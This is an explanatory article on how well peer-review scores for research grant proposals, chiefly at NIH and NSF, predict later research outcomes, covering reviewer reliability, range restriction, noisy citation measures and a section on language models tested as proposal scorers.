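# How Well Research Proposals Predict Research Outcomes

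## What it means for a proposal to predict an outcome

Governments give out much of their money for academic research through competitions between proposals. In a research proposal, scientists describe work they have not yet done, explain why it matters and ask for money to do it. The funder asks other scientists in the field to judge the proposals, a process called peer review, then funds some and declines the rest. Foundations, companies and fellowship programmes choose in similar ways. Some add interviews or a work test, in which a candidate does a graded sample of the job's tasks. All of these judgements come before the research, so each is partly a forecast that anyone with the records can later check against what the research produced.

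Many of the records come from two US government agencies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds biomedical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research across science and engineering. Both changed their procedures in 2025 and 2026, so most studies of how they review proposals describe a system somewhat different from the current one.

### An application at NIH

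Suppose a biologist asks NIH for five years of money to study how a gut bacterium resists antibiotics. NIH sends the application to a study section, a panel of outside scientists in the area, and at least three of them read it closely and write critiques. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), each assigned reviewer gives the application a preliminary score for "overall impact", from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and assesses it on separate criteria. Since January 2025 NIH has grouped these criteria under three headings: the importance of the research, its rigour and feasibility, and the expertise and resources behind it. According to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, from NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute (NIAID), reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit when choosing the overall score, rather than averaging them.

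The preliminary scores determine which applications the panel discusses, usually the better half. Every member, including those who wrote no critique, then votes in private. NIH averages the votes, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes a final score of 13.

Some panels score more harshly than others, so NIH converts many scores into percentiles. NINDS's *Scoring and Summary Statements* defines a percentile as the application's rank among those the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings, with lower percentiles being better. If the section reviewed 240 applications in that time and the biologist's ranked twelfth, its percentile is about 5. Applications that never received a score are ranked at the bottom, according to an archived page, NIH's *Comparison of Success Rates to Percentile Paylines*.

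Until recently, that number could largely determine whether an application was funded. About half of the institutes set a payline, a percentile or score up to which they ordinarily funded applications, though they rejected some within it and funded some beyond it. NIH ended the practice from the January 2026 funding round (NIH, 2025), and the accompanying policy bars institutes from relying on paylines at all (NIH, 2025). Programme officers, the staff scientists who look after a portfolio of grants, now consider the scores and critiques alongside the institute's priorities, the applicant's career stage and existing NIH money, and the geographic spread of grants. An advisory council gives a second opinion, and the institute's director decides. At a webinar in August 2026, Nora Volkow, who directs the drug abuse institute, described staff explaining to her why an application at the first percentile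 should not get funding (transcript in NIH, 2026).

NIH made further changes to peer review because of a backlog from the government shutdown of autumn 2025, and has kept them because applications have reached record numbers. Under the rules in NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels discuss only 30 to 35 per cent of applications. The middle third are labelled "competitive but not discussed" and can still be funded. Only discussed applications get a final score, so some funded projects from these rounds may have no score to compare with their results.

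Money is also tighter. In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous blogger on NIH funding, puts the success rate at about 13 per cent in fiscal 2025, down from about 20, largely because of a switch to multi-year funding. NIH had been funding nearly every application up to roughly the 9th percentile, and that cutoff fell to the 4th. At such rates, small differences between very good scores can decide which proposals are funded.

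NIH has proposed to stop reporting those differences. Under its August 2026 plan, panels would vote as they do now, but applicants, programme staff and institute directors would learn only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" (the next quarter) or "not discussed". NIH says the working group behind the plan had reviewed the literature on how well scores predict scientific outcomes, and that one of its considerations was that scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". The Society for Neuroscience (SfN) objected before comments closed in October. SfN (2026) argued that scores may fail to separate two neighbours in the ranking but still reflect a real difference between an application near the top and one near the bottom. Both positions could be right, since SfN's concerns wider gaps in score than NIH's.

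### A proposal at NSF

At NSF a single official has more say from the start. A programme officer checks that the proposal is complete and then picks outside experts, who review it individually, as a panel, or both. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, they judge it on two criteria, intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). Reviewers write comments and rate the proposal from "excellent" to "poor". If there is a panel, it discusses the proposals and gives advice.

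NSF does not then apply a payline, a score cutoff for funding. The programme officer recommends an award or a refusal to the division director, as NSF's *Merit Review Process* describes, and may favour a risky idea or a field in which the agency wants to build capacity. On an older page, NSF warns applicants that a proposal can be funded without a full set of "excellent" ratings or declined despite having them.

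In December 2025, after a 43-day shutdown and heavy staff losses, NSF cut back its proposal review process (NSF, 2025). The minimum number of reviews fell from three to two. Programme officers may now recommend an award without panel discussion if the individual reviews support it, and panellists can no longer ask to discuss a proposal that an officer has set aside. Most panel summaries should be no longer than five sentences. The formal rule, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), allows a member of NSF's staff to do one of the two reviews. In the biology directorate, panels now focus their discussions on proposals with variable scores, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biological societies.

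As NSF's acting head, Stone (2026) announced trials of "Golden Tickets" in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*. A Golden Ticket lets one reviewer champion a proposal that might not survive a panel's consensus. A White House plan from May 2026 would give political appointees approval power over federal grants. In *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, van Deelen (2026) reported in November that NSF had meant to align its own rules with the plan but had dropped the idea for now.

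At both agencies, then, the reviewers' judgement is separate from the funding decision. A study that compares funded with unfunded proposals tests the whole selection process, including the decisions of the programme officer and the director. To test the reviewers' judgement alone, a study must use their scores or ratings.

### What a reviewer might be predicting

A reviewer who gives the biologist's application a 2 could mean that the project will work, meaning that the team can do the experiments and will get an answer it can interpret. The reviewer could also mean that other scientists will pay attention to the answer, or that it will be useful to patients, engineers or later researchers. A project can easily succeed in one of these ways and fail in another. A careful trial showing that a common treatment does nothing has worked, and it may spare thousands of people the treatment, even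 if few scientists cite it. A startling but wrong claim can get hundreds of citations from people refuting it.

NIH's score combines these predictions. NIH defines impact, in wording that NIAID quotes for applicants, as the likelihood that a project will "exert a powerful influence on its field", and reviewers judge it by considering how important the project is and how likely it is to succeed. Suppose one project has an 80 per cent chance of success and would be worth 10 units if it succeeded, while another has a 20 per cent chance and would be worth 50. The first is four times as likely to succeed, but the second is worth more on average, 10 units against 8. Preferring the second project is therefore not a mistake, but it will look like one four times out of five in a study that counts completed projects.

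NSF assesses usefulness under "broader impacts", a separate criterion from intellectual merit. In a survey that NSF (2025) published, 61 per cent of responding staff gave more weight to intellectual merit than to broader impacts. While 96 per cent found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, just over half found it clear how to assess broader impacts. It would not be surprising if NSF's choices predicted scientific influence better than social benefit.

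### What the outcome measures record

Testing any of these predictions requires a measure of what the research achieved. The available measures are poor, so researchers use stand-ins. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, concluded that there is no "widely used, widely accepted, rigorous" way to measure the quality of scientific output.

The simplest measure of a project's outcome is a count of its publications. Publication is some evidence that the project worked. But a count gives a trivial paper the same weight as a great one, and it misses data sets, software and negative results that nobody wrote up. It also depends on scientists naming the right grant in their acknowledgements, and a laboratory with four grants may credit all four for the same paper.

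Citations measure attention. They identify influential work better than a paper count does, but they accumulate at different speeds in different fields, and some are made to criticise a paper or out of habit. They are also a flawed test of peer review, because the scientists who review proposals belong to the same community as those who cite papers and share its tastes. If both groups favour famous laboratories, review scores will predict citations even where those laboratories' work is no better.

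Patents, and their citations to scientific papers, come closer to measuring usefulness, at least commercial usefulness. They are a fair signal in drug discovery but almost worthless in ecology or pure mathematics, and many patents never lead to a product. Expert ratings of finished work are the only one of these measures that can directly assess the quality of the research. But they take a lot of skilled time, and the experts may disagree with each other or rely on the author's reputation and the citations they already know of.

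Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, told the August webinar that the agency's success lies in improved health and cannot be judged from projects or papers alone, according to NIH's transcript. That is a reasonable aim for an agency, but it is hard to use for judging a review score, because a health gain may arrive decades later and draw on hundreds of grants. A weak link between scores and citations may therefore mean that reviewers forecast badly, or that they were forecasting something citations do not measure.

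### Four ways to grade a forecast

*Predictive validity* is how strongly a judgement made beforehand is related to the outcome measured later. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). If reviewers rate five proposals 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the best, and the projects publish 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 papers respectively, the correlation is 0.3. The calculation multiplies each project's distance above or below the average rating by its distance above or below the average number of papers, then adds up the products. Here they total 3, and they would total 10 if the two orders matched perfectly, so the correlation is 3/10. On NIH's scale low scores are good, so scores that predict output well have a negative correlation with it.

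*Reliability* is how closely independent judges, or repeated judgements, agree about the same proposal or person. If a second panel rates those five proposals 2, 4, 1, 3 and 5, the same arithmetic gives a correlation of 0.5 between the panels. Low reliability limits validity, because a score that changes with the choice of reviewers cannot closely track any outcome. But reviewers can also agree and be wrong, so high reliability does not ensure validity. A final score also does not show how much the reviewers agreed. Jon Lorsch, NIH's deputy director for extramural research, pointed out at the webinar that initial scores of 3, 3 and 3 and initial scores of 1, 3 and 6 can both lead to a panel score of 30.

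*Incremental validity* is how much a judgement improves prediction beyond what the funder already knows, such as the applicant's publication record. In a hypothetical set of 200 projects, half have high scores and half have low ones, and 54 per cent of the high-scoring projects succeed, against 36 per cent of the low-scoring ones. Applicants with strong track records succeed 60 per cent of the time whatever their score, and those with weak records 30 per cent. The gap between high and low scores arises only because applicants with strong records received 80 of the 100 high scores and 20 of the 100 low ones. The scores have predictive validity but no incremental validity, because the funder could have predicted success at least as well from the applicants' CVs.

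The *area under the curve*, or AUC, can be used when outcomes are recorded only as success or failure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a better score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If reviewers gave two successes scores of 8 and 4 out of ten, and three failures 6, 5 and 3, there are six ways to pair a success with a failure. The 8 is higher than all three failures' scores and the 4 is higher only than the 3, so the success has the higher score in four of the six pairs and the AUC is 0.67. AUC counts a minor success the same as a historic one.

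### Picking good projects and making projects good

Even a strong relation between being chosen and doing well can mislead, because the funding itself may improve the outcome. Suppose funded applicants publish ten papers each and rejected applicants publish six. The reviewers may have picked the better scientists, who would have published ten papers without the grant. Or the two groups may have been equally good, and the grant may have enabled the extra four papers. The figures are the same in both cases, so they can't show on their own whether the reviewers chose better than chance.

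Researchers can hold funding constant by checking whether better scores went with better outcomes among funded projects only. Volkow described such a check at the webinar. A stimulus package had let her institute fund applications that fell just short of the usual cutoff, and when staff later compared them with grants that had won by ranking, they "could not find differences". Because both groups were funded, the comparison is relevant to selection. But it leaves out every application that scored badly, and a correlation tends to weaken when outcomes are known only for cases that scored well enough to be selected, a problem known as range restriction. The comparison is therefore not enough to support her broader conclusion that the score "is not predictive of success".

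To isolate the effect of the money, researchers can compare applications just inside a payline with applications just outside it. The two groups are nearly alike in merit, so a sudden jump in output at the line is probably due to the grant. This comparison will be harder to make for grants from 2026 onwards because NIH has abandoned paylines.

This distinction affects what a funder should want from its reviewers. Suppose one laboratory would publish twelve papers with a grant and eleven without, and another would publish eight with a grant and two without. A reviewer who forecasts output correctly will rank the first laboratory higher, even though the grant would add one paper there and six at the second.

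## How far reviewers agree about the same proposal

If one panel scores an application 30 and another scores it 50, at least one has misjudged its prospects. Funders can find such disagreements immediately, whereas papers and patents take years to appear. They can also use the amount of disagreement to calculate the upper limit on how well the scores could predict an outcome.

### The reliability ceiling

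A reviewer's score depends partly on what any competent reviewer would see in the proposal and partly on the particular reviewer and occasion. If the second part is unrelated to how the project turns out, only the first can predict the outcome, and the second makes the score a weaker predictor.

Reliability in this sense is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. The correlation between scores and an outcome equals the correlation between that outcome and the part of the scores that reflects those differences, multiplied by the square root of the reliability. No correlation can exceed 1, so the scores' correlation with any outcome cannot exceed that square root. If reliability is 0.49, the ceiling is 0.7. At that reliability, if the part that reflects real differences correlates 0.5 with later citations, the scores will correlate only 0.35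 with them.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,267 proposals from four UK funding calls in 2023, two for economic and social research and two for engineering and physical sciences. Outside academics had scored each proposal from 1 to 6. The correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal averaged 0.24 and ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 across the calls.

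A single review that reliable has a ceiling of 0.49. Funders usually average several reviews, which helps because the reviewers' peculiarities partly cancel out. Of every 100 units of variation in single scores, 24 come from the proposals and 76 from everything else. Averaging three reviewers leaves the 24 alone and cuts the 76 to about 25, so reliability rises to 24/49, or 0.49. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the general rule, where r is the correlation between single reviewers and n is the number of reviewers averaged:

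reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Reviewers averaged | Reliability if r = 0.24 | Ceiling on correlation with any outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

At this level of agreement, NSF's cut from three reviews to two would lower the ceiling from 0.70 to 0.62. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) started from 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that single reviews had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews that applications typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

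Requiring applicants to review each other's proposals is one way to get that many reviewers. *Applicants as reviewers* (2026) reports a trial in which this produced about ten reviews per proposal. But many of the reviewers were from outside the proposal's discipline, and the table's figure for ten reviewers would apply only if applicants agreed with each other as much as the UK reviewers did.

### How often other reviewers would change the decision

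Low reliability matters most to applicants near the funding line. Graves and colleagues (2011) took Australian panel scores for 2,705 applications, 620 of them funded, and repeatedly redrew the reviewers' scores at random to imitate different panels. Wang (2026) recounts in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* that 59 per cent of the funded applications missed out in at least one draw. Only 9 per cent of all applications won funding in every draw, although the real panels had funded 23 per cent.

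Even the top-ranked proposal may miss out on funding when there are few reviewers. Mayo and colleagues (2006), also summarised by Wang, found that the top proposal in a competition would have missed the cut-off between 9 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on which pair of reviewers it got. Both studies show how much the funder's choice depended on who reviewed the proposals, not that the funder chose the wrong projects.

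### Whether discussion helps

Panel discussion is meant to reduce some of this disagreement. The UK panellists, who scored only proposals that had survived a first cut, agreed more closely than the outside reviewers, with a mean correlation of 0.38. But they gave these scores before their meeting, and some of their agreement probably came from having all read the same reviewers' scores and comments.

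Measuring the effect of discussion requires several panels to judge the same applications. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 scientists with NIH grants to sit on four mock NIH review panels, three in person and one by video. The panels worked from a pool of 25 real cancer applications, with the applicants' identities removed. As at NIH, three reviewers scored each application beforehand, and the panel discussed only the better-scoring half.

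The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Discussion made members of the same panel agree more, raising their average alpha from 0.09 to 0.67 in the final scores. But average agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05, which is no better than chance.

An application given the pseudonym Molloy started with the same average score, 3.0, from its three reviewers in two of the four panels, but ended with different final scores. In one panel, the average was still 3.0 after discussion, and the application got a 30. In the other, the reviewers had moved to 4 by the end of the discussion, when the chair remarked that the concerns raised were serious for such a good score. All three then changed to the worse score of 5, and the application got a 50. Across the four panels, reviewers changed their scores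 more often where colleagues challenged them more, but four panels are too few to establish the cause.

The experiment was small, with only 12 applications discussed by more than one panel, and no money was at stake. But its result fits an earlier one from Finland. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels and gave both the same 65 health research proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

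Panel discussion can still change who gets funded. Wang cites work by Carpenter and colleagues (2015) in which discussion moved about one application in ten across a hypothetical funding line, more often down than up. When a panel's scores converge, that is not evidence that another panel would have converged on the same score.

### Comparing only strong proposals

The lowest estimates of agreement come from applications that were already fairly good. For *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH applications, with about 26 reviews of each. All 48 projects eventually won NIH funding, although half of the applications were earlier versions that NIH had turned down. They estimated a reliability of 0.2 for the average of three reviewers, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12. For ratings of the research's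 importance, reaching 0.5 would take at least 17. Ratings of the applicant were more reliable than ratings of the project, perhaps because reviewers can count publications and past grants.

In a further analysis of reviews of 25 applications, published in 2018, Pier's team estimated an even lower reliability of zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 0.14. Some later writers took this as proof that peer review is arbitrary.

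Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) objected in *When zero may not be zero* that all 25 projects had won funding. Reliability is the variation between proposals divided by the total variation in scores. If a study includes only similar proposals, the variation between them shrinks while the reviewers' noise stays the same, so reliability falls. With two or three reviews per proposal, the usual statistical methods can also give an estimate of exactly zero when the true reliability is higher.

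They then examined the scores reviewers gave before discussion to a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities. Reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three, much better than the earlier studies suggested. When they kept only the best-scoring two-thirds, the estimate fell to zero. That drop probably overstates the problem, because selecting applications by the same scores whose reliability is being measured narrows the differences between proposals. Still, the full-sample results make it hard to argue that NIH reviewers score at random.

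A narrow range of scores can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are when agreement is measured by how close their scores are. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among reviewers of European Union fellowships and training grants, which they attributed partly to the generally high quality of the proposals. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers' scores will rarely differ much, but they may be of little use for telling which proposal is better. The Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had the smallest gaps between its reviewers' scores and also the lowest reliability, because its applications' scores were so similar.

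The objection by Erosheva and colleagues is a good defence of reviewers' ability to weed out weak proposals, but it is much less reassuring about choices near the top, which a funder with little money must make. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, found that pairs of reviewers agreed in 81 to 82 per cent of cases on whether the poorer applications were good enough to fund, but in only 33 to 35 per cent of cases for the best applications. Some of that gap is expected, since two reviewers with strict standards will often both say no. But when NIH funds only to about the 4th percentile, it has to choose between applications that nearly everyone considers good. Erosheva and colleagues themselves doubt that the usual two-stage system, with written scores followed by a panel, is the best way to do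 this.

### Noise or different knowledge

The reliability ceiling can be too low for a funder that deliberately mixes expertise. It assumes that what is peculiar to a reviewer is unrelated to the outcome, but reviewers may disagree because they know different things. Suppose every panel has one statistician, who scores the study design, and one microbiologist, who scores the importance of the question. Their scores might not correlate at all, in which case the Spearman-Brown formula, which treats reviewers as interchangeable, gives their average a reliability of zero. Yet if statisticians agree among themselves, and microbiologists do too, a second panel with the same make-up would produce nearly the same average, and that average might predict outcomes well.

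The Norwegian data give this idea some support. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but disagreement was about 15 per cent greater among specialists. The researchers suggest that specialists see more of the issues on which informed people differ, though they may also have received the most complex applications. Little of the disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently harsh or lenient, since adjusting every reviewer's scores for this reduced it by only about 1.5 per cent. Most of it depended on the particular combination of reviewer and proposal, and it is unclear from the data whether insight or error was the cause. It is equally unclear whether a lone enthusiast on a sceptical panel has seen something the others missed or made a mistake.

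Other evidence points more towards noise. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes a member of Pier's team who was surprised that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but gave different scores from one another for the same number of weaknesses. Discussion also moved Pier's four panels further apart, when it should have brought them closer together if reviewers disagreed mainly because they knew different things. Different knowledge probably accounts for some disagreement but seems unlikely to account for most of it. Even when each reviewer has good reasons, the applicant's chances depend on which reviewers the funder happened to ask.

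### Language models as extra reviewers

Reviewers' time is scarce, so some funders are considering whether large language models could help judge proposals. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses them to identify weak proposals, which people then check quickly. Thelwall and colleagues tested six models on the UK proposals. The funder required them to process the texts on a secure system cut off from the internet, so they used small and medium-sized open models that could run there. They gave the models only the sections on the project's vision and approach. For most models, they requested ten scores per proposal, using differently worded instructions, and averaged them. The models' scores were generally higher and closer together than people's, so the researchers compared rankings.

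The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, correlated 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, while reviewers correlated 0.24 with one another. Its mean correlation with the average reviewer score was higher, at 0.26, because averaging several reviewers' scores reduces noise. If the funder could average an unlimited number of reviewers, a single reviewer's score would correlate about 0.49 with the result and Gemma's just under 0.4. Given two proposals, Gemma would pick the one that reviewers preferred 57 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

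Gemma did worse against the panellists. Its mean correlation with individual panellists was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between the panellists themselves. But the panellists, unlike Gemma, had read the outside reviews. The models also lacked much of each application and were far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports a similar test on 142 proposals for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The models' scores correlated with the reviewers' scores at 0.22 on average. The highest correlation was 0.33, again from Gemma, using titles and summaries alone. With the full text, Gemma's correlation was 0.24. The models may have been recognising topics and methods that reviewers tend to like, and Sandström and Thelwall describe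 the scores as "pattern-based guesses". For the 26 proposals that two expert panels had scored, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81.

Both studies tested whether models agree with reviewers, not whether models predict the results of the research. A model that copied a panel's ranking perfectly would also copy its mistakes. Where a model and a panel disagree, only the projects' later results could show which was more accurate.

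## Why data on funded projects distort the answer

Funders usually learn how a project turned out only if they paid for it, so a study that compares review scores with later papers or citations covers only funded projects. Funded projects with good scores also differ from those with worse scores in ways unrelated to the quality of their proposals. Some of these differences make scores look less predictive than they are, and others more.

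The best-known objection to such studies came from Mark Lindner and Richard Nakamura of NIH's Center for Scientific Review, which runs most of the agency's review panels. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015), they analysed 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008 for new R01 grants, NIH's most common award for a single research project. NIH funded 17.4 per cent of them. They argued that the correlation between scores and citations among funded grants is not a valid test of peer review, because the funded applications cover a narrow range of scores, NIH staff pick the weaker-scoring ones for special reasons and often have them changed, and citations are a poor measure of impact.

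### Missing results for rejected applications

In their data, 97 per cent of the funded applications scored at the 30th percentile or better. This range restriction weakens the correlation between scores and results because funded projects differ less in score than applications as a whole, while luck and everything else that affects results vary about as much.

Lindner and Nakamura illustrate the effect with a test for trainee pilots, which the psychologist Robert Thorndike described in 1949. Scores on the test correlated 0.64 with completing the training, but only 0.18 among the 13 per cent of candidates with the best scores.

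Thorndike also gave a formula for estimating the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those selected. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, set it out for cases where the score alone decides who gets in. Let r be the correlation among funded projects. Let U be the standard deviation of scores (a measure of their spread) among all applicants, divided by the standard deviation among the funded ones. Then:

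correlation among all applicants = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Swapping the two groups in the calculation gives the correlation among funded applicants from the correlation among all applicants. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and a funder takes the top 20 per cent. The funded scores then have 0.468 times the spread of the full set. If the correlation among all applicants is 0.30, the correlation among the funded ones is 0.468 × 0.30 / √(1 − 0.09 × 0.781), or about 0.15.

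| Share of applicants funded | A correlation of 0.30 appears as | A correlation of 0.50 appears as |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Top 20% | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Top 10% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Top 4% | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Most of the drop in the correlation between proposal scores and outcomes comes from leaving out the bottom half of proposals. Even a funder that supports a fairly large share of applicants will therefore see much weaker correlations in its records than if it had funded everyone.

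### Correcting an observed correlation

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) found a correlation of about 0.09 between better scores and citations among NIH grants at the 20th percentile or better. If the underlying scores are normally distributed, U, the ratio of the standard deviation among all applications to that among the top 20%, is 1/0.468, or 2.14. The formula for correcting range restriction then gives 2.14 × 0.09 / √(1 + 0.0081 × 3.57), or about 0.19, as the correlation among all applications.

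But NIH's percentiles are ranks, so applications are spread roughly evenly along them. An even spread from 0 to 100 has a standard deviation of about 28.9, and an even spread from 0 to 20 has one of about 5.8, so U is 5. The same observed correlation then becomes 5 × 0.09 / √(1 + 0.0081 × 24), or about 0.41. With the standard deviation that Fang and colleagues found among the grants they studied, about 5.6, it becomes 0.42.

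The two answers come from the same grants and formula but rest on different assumptions about unfunded applications. The formula extends a straight line from the funded range down to the worst applications, so each step down in score lowers expected citations by the same amount. On the percentile scale, falling from the 50th percentile to the 70th lowers expected citations about as much as falling from the 1st to the 20th. On the normal scale, it lowers them only about a third as much, because applications are bunched together in the middle.

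Results from funded grants cannot show which line is correct for proposals below the funding cutoff, but they make the percentile version hard to believe as it stands. In the NIH records that Fang and colleagues drew on, the average grant had a percentile of about 14 and received 291 citations. Their line loses 9.6 citations per percentile point, so it would reach zero at about the 45th percentile, and more than half of all applications would have an expected citation count below zero. The normal version gives negative counts only from around the 90th percentile. The full correlation might still be well above 0.19 if expected citations fall steeply just below the cutoff and then level off near zero, or lower if mediocre proposals do about as well as good ones.

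The pilot data allow a rare check of the formula, because the correlation for the whole group is known. Applying the formula to the correlation of 0.18 among the top 13 per cent gives 0.39, far below the true 0.64. The formula was not designed for pass-or-fail outcomes like the pilots', but many research outcomes are also recorded that way. Pfaffel and colleagues report that corrected correlations are generally closer to the truth than uncorrected ones, even when the formula's assumptions are somewhat violated. They also find the correction less accurate when few applicants are selected and the correlation is weak, as at NIH.

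Corrections for range restriction can also be too large. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe how hiring researchers overcorrected for decades. These researchers estimated range restriction from studies of job applicants, then applied that estimate to studies of existing employees, most of whom had not been hired using the test in question. Removing this overcorrection and including some newer data lowered the estimates for several selection methods by about 0.2. Sackett and colleagues now advise against correcting unless there is a sound basis for estimating the restriction.

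Corrections for range restriction had raised some of the correlations between scores on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, and later grades from 0.25 to 0.50. In their critique of the GRE, *Predictive validities*, Schonemann and Heene (2009) argue that a test that predicts poorly among admitted students will probably also predict poorly when used to make decisions. The psychologist Cyril Burt held the opposite view, calling it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks people already admitted through it (quoted in Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017, *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*). Burt is right about whether funders should have reviewers at all, since reviewers' work includes screening out bad proposals. But a funder deciding whether to trust the difference between the 3rd and the 8th percentile needs to know how well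 scores predict results among strong applications, and the uncorrected correlation comes closer to measuring that.

### Noisy outcomes

Luck and the citing habits of a field add noise to citation counts, which weakens the correlation just as noise in the scores does. Charles Spearman's formula of 1904 combines the two:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of outcome measure)

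Suppose the scores, noise included, correlate 0.30 with real influence, and half of the variation in citations reflects real influence. The scores' correlation with citations is then 0.30 × √0.5, or 0.21. Restricting the data to the top-scoring 20 per cent of proposals lowers it to about 0.10, close to the NIH figure. A moderately useful score could therefore produce the very weak correlation in the NIH data.

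Researchers can use Spearman's formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) shows that in small samples the result can exceed 1, which is impossible for a correlation. A more basic difficulty with research is that finding out how reliably citations measure influence would require a better measure of influence to compare them with.

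Citations are also heavy-tailed, with a few projects receiving a large share of the total. Among NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 2008, the median was 116 citations, the mean 291 and the standard deviation 574. A correlation based on these counts can depend heavily on a few highly cited grants. The range-restriction formula also assumes that outcomes vary equally at every score, which is unlikely if better-scoring grants produce more of the extreme successes.

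Some studies avoid part of this problem by reporting a slope, such as the percentage drop in citations for each point of score. Random noise in the outcome makes the slope less certain but does not bias it. Selecting projects by score does not bias it either, provided the relation is a straight line. The same data can therefore give a tiny correlation and a slope large enough to matter to a funder.

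Lindner and Nakamura argue that citations are biased as well as noisy. They point to evidence that papers with strong, statistically significant effects get more citations than equally relevant papers with weak or null results, and that even papers cited more than 1,000 times often cannot be reproduced. Citations will therefore understate how well reviewers forecast if the reviewers prefer careful studies, and overstate it if they also favor striking results.

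### Money, prestige and timing

Scores can also affect how much money and time a funded project gets. Lindner and Nakamura found that NIH usually awarded less of both than applicants requested, and that the cuts were larger for applications with worse scores. A laboratory with a better score may publish more simply because it got more of what it requested, which strengthens the correlation between scores and publications.

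One remedy is to divide output by the size of the grant. Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, reviewed 48 studies of review decisions and later results. Studies of grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute found no correlation between scores and output per dollar, but researchers who reanalysed NIH data without dividing by the budget found a moderate one. Differences in funding may well explain some of that correlation. But dividing by the budget can overcorrect, because there is some evidence that doubling a grant less than doubles its output. Large projects then look less productive, including those that were large for good scientific reasons.

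Prestige also raises the correlation if reviewers and citing scientists both favour famous laboratories. Li and Agha's 2015 study, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, tested for this by comparing applicants with similar publication records, careers, past grants and institutions. The link between scores and citations became about a quarter weaker. The controls may have missed some of the effect of prestige. But controlling for these factors also discounts cases where reviewers rightly favoured a better scientist, so it is useful for measuring incremental validity but too strict for measuring predictive validity.

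Timing alone can create a correlation between scores and citations. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while NIH's paylines became stricter. Newer grants therefore tended to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha removed this distortion by comparing only grants that the same study section reviewed in the same year, and the link between scores and citations remained.

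### Changes and exceptions after review

A score rates the application the panel read, which may differ from the project NIH pays for. Staff can ask an applicant to fix a weak design or drop an experiment the reviewers criticised, but nobody revises the score afterwards. If the applications with worse scores improve most, their results will be closer to those of the others, and the correlation between scores and results will fall.

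Lindner and Nakamura infer that negotiations improved weaker-scoring projects, because projects with worse scores had larger cuts to their budgets and durations and longer delays before an award. But larger cuts and longer delays do not show that the projects got better. Smaller budgets probably hold results back, which would make scores look more predictive, so the net effect of these negotiations is unknown.

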